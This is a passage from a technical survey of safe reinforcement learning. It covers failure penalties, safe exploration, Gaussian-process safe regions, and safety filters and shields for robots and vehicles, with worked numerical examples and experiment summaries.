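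The penalty has to grow with the temperature $\alpha$. Suppose a state has one safe and one unsafe action, and the penalty makes the unsafe action's value 10 lower than the safe one's. The policy then takes the unsafe action about once in 22,000 steps at $\alpha = 1$, and about once in eight at $\alpha = 5$. Even at the lower rate, the chance of at least one unsafe action in 10,000 such steps is 37%.

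The entropy bonus also has the useful side effect of favoring states with more safe actions. In a state with $n$ safe actions, a safe policy's entropy is at most $\ln n$. In a grid with four moves, a cell next to a cliff has only three safe ones, so its maximum bonus is $1.10\,\alpha$ instead of $1.39\,\alpha$. The agent therefore tends to avoid such cells and, to a lesser extent, the cells that lead to them. As the temperature $\alpha$ rises, the most probable path moves further from the cliff and takes longer to reach the goal.

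Massiani and von Rohr's group tested whether this distance protects against disturbances. They trained policies for a pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot without noise at ten temperatures, with 25 random seeds each, then ran the modes of the learned policies with random noise added to every action. The pendulum started upright, and the reward increased as it approached a lean of 40°. Its motor was too weak to hold that angle, and reaching 90° counted as failure.

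| Noise of up to half the maximum action | Low temperature (0.1) | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum: episodes without failure | 16% | 100% (at 0.9) |
| Hopper: episodes without failure | 31% | 92% (at 0.8) |

The pendulums trained at higher temperatures stood more upright but earned less reward. Some of the hoppers learned to stand still, which is very safe but useless for locomotion. The hopper results also varied widely between seeds, and at the highest temperature 11% of episodes failed even without noise. These are good results for a method that needs only a bonus and a penalty, but the robustness has only been shown experimentally. Unlike the robust safe sets of control theory, it comes with no bound on the disturbances a policy can withstand.

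### What changes with neural networks

The proof for deterministic systems requires that values inside the kernel not depend on values outside it. A neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so training it to output a very low value just outside the kernel can also lower its estimates for safe states nearby. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis no longer holds in this case, and they leave open whether a finite penalty still ensures safety.

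Choosing a very large penalty, as the theory advises, can therefore backfire. *CSPO* (2026) warns that large coefficients make the gradient estimates noisier and the learned behaviour too cautious. The form of the penalty also matters. Suppose each unit of cost above the limit earns 1 extra unit of reward. If the penalty is $\rho$ times the excess, the best policy stays within the limit as soon as $\rho$ is greater than 1. If the penalty is $\rho$ times the square of the excess, the best policy still exceeds the limit by $1/(2\rho)$, which approaches zero only as $\rho$ goes to infinity. The penalties in this section are of the first kind because they are proportional to the discounted risk.

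An agent that receives many penalties before it has learned to earn rewards may stop acting. *RLVP* (2026) calls this the "inaction trap" and recommends that the reward for completing the task remain the main learning signal. In theory, a penalty above the threshold does not affect which safe policy is best, but it can determine which policy training finds.

Designers usually choose a penalty by trial and error. *Position* (2025), which argues for explicit constraints in deep learning, gives the example of a classifier that must use only a limited share of its connections. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method needed one. The paper adds that penalty coefficients rarely carry over to another problem. In reinforcement learning, changing $\gamma$ or the time step is enough to change the threshold.

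### Requirements that no single reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask which tasks a reward that depends only on the current state and action can express. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, since training in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. By this standard, a single reward can express a task with several objectives only if the task ranks policies by a weighted sum of those objectives. This excludes most such tasks, including maximizing reward while keeping another quantity below a limit, putting safety first and using reward only to break ties, and making the worst-performing objective as good as possible.

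The delivery vehicle shows the problem with the second of these. With a crash penalty of 500, the shortcut is worth 4.9 per trip and the detour 8, so the best policy is safe. But a vehicle that stays in the garage earns 0, so it ranks below one that takes the shortcut and crashes once in a hundred trips. A larger penalty corrects this case, but a policy that mostly takes the detour and very rarely takes the shortcut will still rank above staying in the garage.

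Risk aversion is also hard to express as a reward. Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists usually model this by applying a curved function to the total return. Skalse and Abate prove that for $\gamma \ge 0.5$ no new reward can have the same effect for all conceivable trajectories, because if two rewards rank every trajectory in the same order, their returns differ only by a scale factor and a constant.

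Their last class consists of "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do instead of what it does, such as "always be able to return to the start". For each known environment there is a reward that expresses such a task, but no single reward expresses it in all environments, except in trivial cases. In the side effects gridworld, for instance, whether the agent can undo a push depends on where the walls are, so a reward that forbids irreversible pushes needs a new list of forbidden states for every layout. By contrast, the designer can penalise a failure such as a crash in any environment without listing the states that lead to it, although the size of the penalty may have to change.

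None of this contradicts the penalty theorem, which concerns only which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate note that every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward, and their results concern how the other policies are ranked.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which no fixed weighting of the objectives singles out the best policy. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two available moves with a fair coin at every step solves the task. A fixed weighting gives the agent 1 point per step at the base and a fixed number of points per step in each region. If both regions are worth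 less than 1 point, the agent spends half its time at the base and need not visit both regions. If one region is worth more than 1 point and more than the other region, the agent stays there forever. If both are worth exactly 1 point, all policies earn the same total.

One solution is to let the weights change while the agent is running and to include them in the state. A region's weight rises when the agent has spent too little time there, so the weights record where the agent has fallen short. Under mild assumptions, the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability one, although the agent may violate them temporarily at any point.

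Enlarging the state also lets a penalty enforce a limit on a total. If the state includes how much of the limit the agent has used, exceeding the limit becomes a failure like any other. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) uses the accumulated cost in this way to handle limits on the average cost, on the probability of exceeding a budget and on the average of the worst outcomes. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) compares its reward with that of an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues, which enforces the budget with certainty by giving a reward of minus infinity once it is gone. The paper's own reward stays bounded, which makes it possible to prove limits on how much an agent loses and how far it exceeds the budget while learning.

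### How far a better reward is the answer

The defender of the reward hypothesis is largely right about a hard ban on known failures in a deterministic system with a nonempty kernel. An ordinary reward can include such a ban, and the designer needs only rough bounds to choose a sufficient penalty. The defender's argument is weaker for a positive risk limit, because the right penalty only makes good and bad policies score equally. It is also weaker for requirements about what must remain possible, because the reward has to change with the environment.

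A larger penalty also makes imperfect policies safer, provided training still works. Suppose a delivery vehicle's average return is within 1% of the optimum of 8. With a crash penalty of 500, it could be taking the shortcut on 2.6% of its trips and crashing about once in 3,900 trips. With a penalty of 50,000, the same shortfall allows at most one crash in about 620,000 trips. Guaranteeing this limit still requires knowing the optimal return and measuring the policy's average return very precisely.

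In theory, the value function could provide the proof instead. Massiani and colleagues show that in continuous time, if the penalty is above the threshold, the kernel consists of exactly the states whose value is above a certain cutoff. If the kernel is closed and bounded and the value is smooth enough inside it, the value minus the cutoff is a barrier function. If a neural network estimated the value, this proof would have the same gap as proofs based on other learned barrier functions.

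## Why learning by trial and error breaks constraints

A large enough penalty for failure can make the best policy safe, but an ordinary agent discovers the penalty by failing. A delivery vehicle with no experience has to crash on the shortcut before it learns to prefer the detour. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) distinguishes general safe reinforcement learning, which needs a safe final policy, from safe exploration, which also needs every policy the agent runs while learning to be safe. Each of those policies has to be safe for all future time, because changing the policy cannot save a car that is already too close to the wall to stop.

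### Two environments that look the same

Suppose a delivery vehicle has always taken a detour, which earns a reward of 8 per trip, and has never crossed a certain bridge. Environments A and B are identical except for this bridge. In A, the bridge holds, and crossing it earns a reward of 10 per trip. In B, the bridge collapses under the vehicle.

Until the vehicle first drives onto the bridge, it observes the same things in both environments, so any learning algorithm behaves the same way in both. Let $q$ be the probability that the algorithm ever tries the bridge. Then

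$$\Pr(\text{failure in B}) = q, \qquad \Pr(\text{ever earning 10 in A}) = q.$$

A learner that is certain to be safe in B has $q = 0$, so it takes the detour forever in A. To be certain of finding the best route in A, it needs $q = 1$, which means it destroys the vehicle in B. Random choices don't help, because a learner with at most a 1% chance of failing in B has at most a 1% chance of finding the better route in A.

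More trips on the detour would not change this, since they look the same in both environments. The argument assumes that nothing the vehicle has seen is related to the bridge's strength. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes the need to identify catastrophic actions without trying them as a fundamental obstacle, and groups earlier methods by the assumptions they use to get around it.

### Falling off the cliff

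In an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent learns the best route across a grid but keeps falling off a cliff beside it. The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right, and the ten cells between these corners are the cliff. Each step earns a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 steps. The agent explores by picking a random move 10% of the time, and on this route some of those moves take it off the cliff.

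Q-learning learns the values of the shortest route. But at each of 11 points on this route, one of the four possible moves leads over the cliff, and the agent makes that move by chance 2.5% of the time. Its chance of falling on each attempt is therefore about $1 - 0.975^{11} \approx 24\%$, and experience does not reduce it while the exploration rate stays the same.

A related algorithm, Sarsa, learns a longer route away from the edge. Its update differs from that of Q-learning in one term. Instead of the value of the best next action, it uses the value of the action $a'$ that the agent actually takes next:

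$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\, r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\big]$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* explains that Q-learning evaluates the policy without exploration, while Sarsa evaluates it including its random moves. In a textbook experiment, Sarsa's return settles at roughly −25 per episode and Q-learning's at roughly −50, although Q-learning's route would return −13 without exploration.

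Sarsa's caution depends on the exploration rate. *On-Policy Learning*, a section of another textbook, gives an example in which the agent can go right or up. With 20% exploration, Sarsa learns a value of 9.27 for right and 7.90 for up, so the agent usually goes right. With 10% exploration, the values are 13.04 and 13.95, so the agent usually goes up, which is more dangerous. In the cliff example, if the exploration rate gradually drops to zero, Sarsa also ends up with the path along the edge. Even when Sarsa does learn to keep the agent away from the edge, the agent has to fall off the cliff several times first.

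Lowering the exploration rate makes falls rarer, but the convergence theorem for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, including every step off the cliff.

### Knowledge that breaks the deadlock

A designer can supply an initial safe set and a policy that stays inside it. This gives the vehicle a safe place to start, but no evidence that anything outside the set is safe. With a backup controller that can bring it back from outside the set, the vehicle can try something new as long as it can still return.

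A bound on how fast the dynamics can change lets the agent infer that some actions it has not tried are safe. Suppose the vehicle has taken a bend at 10 m/s with 2 m of clearance, and the designer knows that each extra metre per second reduces the clearance by at most 0.5 m. Any speed up to 14 m/s is then safe. If the vehicle tries 13 m/s and measures a clearance of 1.4 m, speeds up to 15.8 m/s are safe too. In general, if an action has margin $m$ and the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the action, every action within a distance of $m/L$ is safe. The bound $L$ is called a Lipschitz constant, and it rules out abrupt drops in the margin. If the road has a patch of ice that the vehicle only reaches above 13 m/s, the bound is false, and speeds above 13 m/s may be unsafe.

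With enough prior knowledge, the agent does not have to learn about safety. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a method called ATACOM, which uses formulas for the constraints and knowledge of the system's dynamics to convert each action the agent proposes into a safe one. The agent then explores only to find reward.

A known safe action can be enough to keep an agent within a limit on average cost while it explores. *Learning When Not to Learn* notes that methods of this type generally assume a bound on the violation at any single step and a known amount of slack in the safe policy. Suppose the limit is 0.5 per step, the safe action costs 0.3 on average, and no action costs more than 1. The agent can choose an unknown action 28% of the time and stay within the limit even if that action always costs 1, whereas a strict ban on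 failure leaves no such slack.

Another approach limits how far the policy moves between measurements. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), each update uses up at most half of the safety margin the data can confirm. Under several assumptions, including limits on how sharply the constraint values can change, the probability that every exploration policy over $T$ iterations keeps a positive margin is at least $1 - T\delta$. A 99% guarantee over 1,000 iterations requires a $\delta$ of at most one in 100,000.

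### Growing a safe region from data

In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) combined these kinds of knowledge in an early method for continuous systems. They state that safe learning of this kind is impossible without further assumptions. They assume an approximate model of the system, Lipschitz bounds on the dynamics and the policy, an initial policy that is safe in a small region, and a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity from stability theory.

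A Gaussian process learns the difference between the approximate model and the real system. This is a statistical model that gives a prediction $\mu$ for every state and action, along with a standard deviation $\sigma$ that is small near existing data and larger further away. The theory requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\| f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a) \| \le \beta_n\, \sigma_n(s,a)$$

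for all states and actions at once, and after every number $n$ of measurements. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a policy and find the highest energy level below which the energy is certain to fall at every step, even if the prediction errs by as much as the bound allows. The states below this level form the current safe region.
2. Among the actions that are certain to keep the system in this region, take the one whose outcome is most uncertain.
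3. Add the measurement to the Gaussian process and return to the first step.

Suppose the energy in some state is 2, and the model predicts that it will fall to 1.5, give or take 0.8. The energy could rise to 2.3, so the state stays outside the region. If measurements at lower energies narrow the uncertainty to 0.3, the next energy is at most 1.8 and the state passes the check. In practice the energy has to fall by slightly more, because the computer checks only a grid of states and relies on Lipschitz bounds for the states in between.

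Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, an idealised version of their method never leaves the true safe region during learning. After a finite number of measurements, it also explores at least as much as a learner that started in the same place and knew, to a chosen accuracy, the energy of the next state from anywhere in the safe set. The proof requires a known limit on how complicated the unknown part of the dynamics can be.

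They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum that had to balance upright, with a motor too weak to recover from large angles. The initial model assumed too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the algorithm had trained a neural network policy with a much larger safe region, and the pendulum never fell. However, to learn faster they fixed $\beta$ at 2, which gives high confidence for each state separately instead of for all states together, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the experiment. A Gaussian variable has a 2.3% chance of exceeding its mean by more than two standard deviations. If the errors at 50 states were independent, all 50 would stay within that bound only about 32% of the time. Errors at nearby states are correlated, so the real figure is probably higher.

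Trusting a model can be unsafe if the model is wrong. In a pendulum experiment in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), the safe region calculated from a model with the wrong mass and friction included unsafe states. The learning algorithm started from angles within 5° of upright and gave a cautious estimate of the safe region instead.

### The failures an agent has to know about

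An agent may not need to learn the whole boundary between safe and unsafe actions. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) start from a nominal policy, the one the designer would run if safety were no concern. They ask which actions a controller must forbid if, in each state, it picks the permitted action closest to the nominal one.

Their answer is the critical set. For each state in the viability kernel, it contains the unsafe actions that are at least as close to the nominal action as the nearest safe action is. They prove that a set of permitted actions that includes the nearest safe actions gives the same behaviour as perfect knowledge of the kernel if and only if it excludes the whole critical set. It doesn't matter if the set wrongly permits other unsafe actions, because the controller never chooses them.

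The grid car has 11 unsafe actions in the 12 states of its kernel. How many are critical depends on the driver:

| Nominal policy | Critical actions |
|---|---|
| Always brake | 0 of 11 |
| Keep the current speed | 7 of 11 |
| Always speed up | 11 of 11 |

A driver who keeps a steady speed never needs to know that speeding up at distance 2 and speed 1 leads to a crash.

This also makes random exploration unnecessary. If the agent follows the nominal policy wherever its current estimate permits, it keeps encountering critical actions until it has excluded them. In a test on a simple simulated hovercraft, the agent collected 196 samples over 20 episodes. Its final estimate missed 43% of the safe state-action pairs, but its actions differed from the ideal ones by only 2% of the action range on average. When the nominal policy was random, almost every safe action mattered, and the estimate missed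 only 9% of the safe pairs.

In the first test, the agent failed four times while learning. The result reduces how much an agent has to learn, but the agent still learns about critical actions by taking them. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019), which introduced the learning algorithm used in the test, recommends its approach for systems where failures are "costly but not critical". In reinforcement learning, the nominal policy also changes during training, and the critical set changes with it.

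### Exploring with a way back

A more recent method, from Goodall and Belardinelli's *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), relies on a backup controller. It assumes that the designer supplies a simple linear controller and a set of states that the system never leaves while that controller runs, under any permitted disturbance. The system starts in this set. Before each action, a Gaussian process predicts what would happen if the agent took the action once and the backup controller then ran for $N$ steps. The prediction is a series of ellipsoids that should contain the state with high probability. If every ellipsoid lies in the safe area and the last one also lies inside the backup controller's set, the agent may take the action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

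The probability that a whole run stays safe is at least 1 minus the sum of the risks at each step. For a simulated hopping robot that takes 1,000 steps with a risk of one in 10,000 per step, that probability is at least 90%. This bound assumes Lipschitz dynamics, a well-calibrated Gaussian process and predictions that follow a Gaussian distribution.

The guaranteed safety is also lower than the stated figure. The algorithm sets the size of each ellipsoid from the Gaussian distribution of a single variable, which gives 3.7 standard deviations for a risk of one in 10,000. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid of that size contains only 99.2% of the distribution. The risk of crossing a given flat side of the safe area at one predicted step is still at most one in 10,000, but these risks add up over all the sides and all the predicted steps.

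Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks, including balancing a pole, driving up a hill and steering round obstacles, and ran each task five times. At the end of training, the measured safety probability was 100% on all ten. This figure does not include violations during training, and Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the agent violated constraints early on, before the Gaussian process had enough data to be well calibrated.

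The hopping robot was perfectly safe because the backup controller took over at every step. It earned the full reward for staying upright, but the learned policy never controlled it. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that performance depends critically on the quality of the backup controller and the size of its set.

### Errors in the learned estimates

An agent that relies on a learned safety value tends to choose actions whose safety it overestimates. Suppose a state has ten actions, all slightly unsafe, with a true safety value of −0.1 each. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, any one action has a 31% chance of looking safe (an estimate above zero). The chance that at least one of the ten looks safe is about 97%, and the agent will choose whichever looks best.

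Such errors are often largest where the agent has little data, as Hao and colleagues found in their 2026 emergency-braking experiment. A cautious agent has little data about dangerous states, so its errors are often largest there.

Learned models of the dynamics have errors too. Goodall and Belardinelli checked their Gaussian assumption by drawing 5,000 samples from the model at each predicted step. On one obstacle task, the samples failed a test for a Gaussian distribution at 13 of 21 steps. They consider the distributions close enough to Gaussian in most of their environments, and with so many samples the test detects even small differences. But the guarantee concerns outcomes that occur once in 10,000 samples, and 5,000 samples would contain an average of 0.5 such outcomes. Checking these outcomes directly, with 99% confidence, would take about 46,000 samples before every action, so the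 method uses a formula instead.

### Conditions that change after training

Even a perfect estimate describes only the system that produced the data. Suppose a controller measures a vehicle's braking deceleration as 5 m/s² while the vehicle is empty. A full load makes the vehicle 25% heavier, so the same braking force slows it at only 4 m/s². If the controller still uses the 5 m/s² estimate, it may brake too late.

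More data from the empty vehicle can make the controller more dangerous when the vehicle is loaded. After a few measurements, the braking estimate might be 5 ± 1 m/s², and a cautious controller would allow for braking as weak as 4 m/s². After thousands of measurements, the range might shrink to 5 ± 0.1 m/s². The region the controller treats as safe then grows to include states from which the loaded vehicle cannot stop in time.

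In 2025 experiments on pendulums and hopping robots, Massiani and von Rohr's group trained policies without noise at a low temperature. These policies failed in most episodes once the group added strong noise to the actions.

A designer who expects the load to vary can include it in the state, if the vehicle can measure it, or treat it as a disturbance and assume the heaviest permitted load. The vehicle can also keep comparing its measured braking with the prediction and slow down when the two differ. This works only if the vehicle brakes gently at some point before it needs to brake hard.

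## Adding the guarantee from outside: safety filters and restricted actions

A designer who already knows a safe set can use a safety filter to enforce it before the agent has learned it. The filter is a separate component that checks each action the policy outputs and replaces any that would take the system out of the safe set. The guarantee then depends on the filter rather than the policy, so the policy can be an unverified neural network or one that has only just started to learn.

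### What a filter does at each step

In state $s$, the policy proposes an action $a$. The filter computes which states that action could lead to. If they are all in the safe set, the filter passes the action on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes an action that keeps the system in the safe set. The system carries out the filter's action, $\phi(s,a)$, and the cycle repeats from the new state.

Suppose an untrained agent drives the grid car and always proposes to speed up. At distance 3 and speed 1, speeding up is safe, so the car moves to distance 1 at speed 2. The agent then proposes speed 3, but the only safe speed is 1. The filter substitutes 1, and the car reaches the wall at that speed. The agent proposes speed 2, the filter substitutes 0, and the car stops. It stays at the wall as long as the agent keeps proposing to drive on.

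Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, divide a filter into a monitor that tests the proposal, a rule for changing it, and a fallback policy that can keep the system safe. They call a filter perfect, or least restrictive, if it changes an action only when that action could take the system out of the viability kernel. With $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for the safe actions in state $s$, this means

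$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ whenever } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

For most robots, nobody can compute a perfect filter, so practical filters use smaller or approximate safe sets and test actions in several ways.

### Four ways to test an action

If the designer has computed the safety value $V$ by reachability analysis, the filter can accept an action when $V \ge 0$ at every state that could follow. Otherwise it switches to the action with the best worst-case value. For the car at 20 m/s, the filter does nothing until the wall is about 40 m away, then brakes fully. This filter restricts the agent as little as possible, but Hsu and colleagues warn that it can cause chatter, where control jumps back and forth between the agent's actions and the overrides if the agent keeps trying to leave the safe set.

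A barrier function $h$ gives smoother corrections. The filter looks for the action closest to the proposal that satisfies the barrier condition:

$$\phi(s,a) = \arg\min_{u} \|u - a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

At 20 m/s and 60 m from the wall, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. If the agent proposes 4 m/s², the filter doesn't change it, and if the agent proposes 1 m/s², the filter applies 2.5. The car begins to slow down at 80 m instead of 40 m, which makes the ride gentler but rules out some safe actions. The calculation is fast enough to run at every control step if the action enters the dynamics linearly. Finding $h$ is the hard part. A smooth $V$ is a barrier function, so a designer who has $V$ can use it as $h$.

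Model predictive shielding requires neither function. The designer supplies a model of the system, a fallback policy such as full braking, and a set of states that the fallback never leaves, such as those in which the car is parked. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It simulates the proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the fallback policy for a fixed time.
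3. If the simulated path avoids failure and ends in the parked states, it accepts the action. Otherwise it applies the fallback immediately.

Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s at 40.5 m from the wall, with fifty control steps a second. One more step at constant speed leaves 40.1 m, which is enough to stop, so the filter accepts it. Another such step would leave only 39.7 m, so the filter brakes, and the car stops 10 cm from the wall. The fallback is sure to work because the previous test simulated it from this same state. If the model is exact and the fallback works from the starting state, the car will therefore always be safe. With disturbances, the filter has to check every path they could cause, and Goodall and Belardinelli's recovery method does this with predicted ellipsoids.

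For a system with finitely many states, computer scientists use a shield, which either replaces the agent's unsafe actions or gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed computing a shield automatically from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about sequences of events. The calculation is the deletion algorithm for the viability kernel, with the environment treated as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome for the agent. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) reports that current methods handle models with billions of states, partly by leaving out features that don't affect safety, such as a drone's destination.

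When no action is completely safe, a shield can allow any action that keeps the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps at or below $\varepsilon$, assuming the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. If the agent keeps taking risks instead, its total risk can exceed $\varepsilon$. Suppose the limit is 10% and a risky action fails 8% of the time. The shield allows this action at every step, because the agent could always stop taking risks afterwards. An agent that takes it four times in a row has a 28% chance of failing. Könighofer and colleagues accept this drawback because methods that keep track of earlier risks tend to be too cautious and are hard to compute.

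They also tested such shields on a simulated drone that had to deliver a package between buildings in gusty wind. Agents with a risk limit of 3% or 5% learned faster and earned more reward than an agent without a shield. With a limit of zero, the agent had to fly around the buildings and earned less reward.

### Why a perfect filter does not lower the best safe return

Overriding an agent's actions might seem likely to spoil its learning. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves that a perfect filter does not lower the return that the agent can eventually reach, compared with other safe policies. The theorem makes four assumptions:

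1. The viability kernel is nonempty and closed, and the states and actions meet some technical conditions.
2. Every training episode starts in the kernel.
3. The transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
4. A perfect filter exists, and it does not change either.

Under these assumptions, the system never leaves the kernel during training, whatever the learning algorithm does, because the filter by definition allows only actions that lead to another state in the kernel.

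By the same theorem, an algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes still converges with the filter in place. The filter can be treated as part of the agent's environment. Action $a$ then leads to the next state $s'$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a))$ and earns $r(s, \phi(s,a))$. These transitions and rewards define another ordinary Markov decision process, so the original convergence proof applies, provided the algorithm's conditions, such as sufficient exploration, also hold in the new process.

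Finally, suppose the agent learns a policy whose return in the filtered environment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Then the policy and filter together are within $\varepsilon$ of the best return of any safe policy. To prove this, compare the Bellman equation of the filtered environment with that of an agent restricted to safe actions. As $a$ ranges over all actions, $\phi(s,a)$ ranges over exactly the safe ones, so for any value function $V$

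$$\max_{a} \Big[ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,\phi(s,a))\, V(s') \Big] = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \Big].$$

Both problems therefore have the same Bellman equation. Discounting makes the update a contraction, so the equation has only one solution, and the two problems have the same optimal values.

The can-collecting robot illustrates the theorem and its limits. When the robot's charge is low, a perfect filter replaces searching with another action, such as waiting. The agent can still propose recharging, which is better than waiting, so the filter's choice of replacement doesn't affect the best return. Starting from high charge, the filtered robot can reach the cautious policy's value of 13.79, but not the 16.48 of the best unsafe policy. The safety requirement itself causes this difference, so every safe policy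 falls short of 16.48 by at least that much.

A filter also changes what it means for a policy to be nearly optimal. Without one, a policy with 99.5% of the best return might crash once in 200 episodes. A perfect filter prevents crashes under any policy, so a suboptimal policy only earns less reward.

If the filter uses a safe set smaller than the kernel, then by the same argument, the agent can reach the best return among the policies the filter permits. But that return may be well below the best that any safe policy can achieve.

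The proof credits each outcome to the action the agent proposed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the value estimate on the executed action instead, so that it describes what the system did. Crediting the proposed action works as long as the filter stays the same, but if an engineer later relaxes the filter, the estimates for formerly blocked actions will still describe the actions that replaced them. *FAITH* (2026), which proves a similar equivalence for a perfect filter, trains its filter alongside the task policy, so its agent learns in an environment that keeps changing.

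### The Safety Gymnasium experiment

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tests the theory with a simulated car on two Safety Gymnasium tasks. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed goal without touching any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast around a circle but must stay inside a wall. The state has 72 dimensions in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task. That is far too many for a grid, so the researchers used a discounted reachability equation to learn a safety value and a fallback policy with neural networks.

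They built two filters from these networks. The value filter checks only the learned value. The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car stops safely. With both filters, they trained the task policy using soft actor-critic. For comparison, they also trained plain soft actor-critic, with episodes that ended at the first violation, and CPO, which limits the expected total cost. Each method ran with five random seeds, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

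| Method | Violations in training | Final return on Goal | Final return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout filter | None | About the same as the value filter | Highest |
| Value filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter | About the same as the rollout filter | Similar to plain soft actor-critic |
| Plain soft actor-critic | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | No higher than with a filter | Similar to the value filter |
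| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower | Close to none |

The paper shows the returns only as learning curves. With much longer training, CPO caught up on Goal and roughly matched plain soft actor-critic on Circle. The rollout filter also sped up learning on Circle, probably because the reward for speed leads an unfiltered car into the wall.

These are strong results, but the zero covers only the training of the task policy. The fallback policy had already trained for two million steps before it could be part of any filter, which is harmless in a simulator but would not be on a real car. A simulated rollout can also be exact when the simulator is the environment, whereas a real car's filter has to rely on an imperfect model. Finally, the rollout filter was not shown to be least restrictive, so the theorem does not fully explain its high return.

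The value filter's violations came from errors in its neural network. The researchers had also tried a range of safety thresholds and kept the one that best combined high return with few violations. On a real system, such a search could cause crashes.

### When many proposals lead to the same action

The theorem describes what the agent can eventually learn, but a filter can still make learning harder. With a barrier filter, a car at 20 m/s and 60 m from the wall brakes at 2.5 m/s² whether the agent proposes braking at 2 m/s², not braking or accelerating fully. All three proposals earn the same reward, so the agent can't tell from the reward that the first was much closer to right than the last.

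Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They compare two ways to train with a filter that picks the safe action closest to the proposed one. One treats the filter as part of the environment, as in the theorem above. The other makes it the last layer of the policy network, so that training can calculate how changing the proposed action would change the executed action. They prove that, under mild assumptions, the best values are the same for both.

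Aliasing is more harmful when the filter is part of the policy. For the car, the executed braking is the larger of 2.5 and the proposal, so when the proposal is below 2.5, the derivative of the executed braking with respect to it is zero, and that state contributes nothing to the update. With several action variables, the update loses the component perpendicular to the boundary of the safe actions but keeps the parallel component. If the filter is part of the environment, a separate network estimates the return of each proposal. It only approximates the region where the return is flat, so its estimate may still have some useful slope there.

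A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and executed actions, so that the agent learns to propose safe actions itself. With an exact closest-action filter, the penalty doesn't change the best achievable return, because a policy can always avoid it by proposing the action the filter would have executed. Markgraf and colleagues found in experiments that policies with the filter built in did worse at first, but with suitable penalties they matched or outperformed the other arrangement in a range of environments.

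### Filters that intervene too often

Finding some safe set is usually easy, since a robot that never moves will not hit anything in a static environment. Hsu and colleagues recall overly cautious early self-driving prototypes that gave up on merging into moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead. In model predictive shielding, the fallback policy largely determines how often the filter intervenes. If the car's fallback brakes at only 2.5 m/s², it needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s, so the filter intervenes 40 m earlier than necessary.

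Even a good fallback can cause needless interventions. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot that had to get through a narrow hallway to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the hallway kept sweeping through at twice the robot's top speed, and the only shelter was a pocket in the side wall. The fallback policy was to drive back to the pocket.

Model predictive shielding tests only whether the robot can follow its own plan for one more step and then retreat. Each time the obstacle approached, the filter sent the robot back, and it never reached the goal. A related method, gatekeeper, also tests whether the robot could follow its plan for longer before retreating. Once gatekeeper found a safe path further towards the goal, it let the robot leave the pocket.

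| Filter | Time under the robot's own controller | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function based on the fallback | 28.8% | No |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes |

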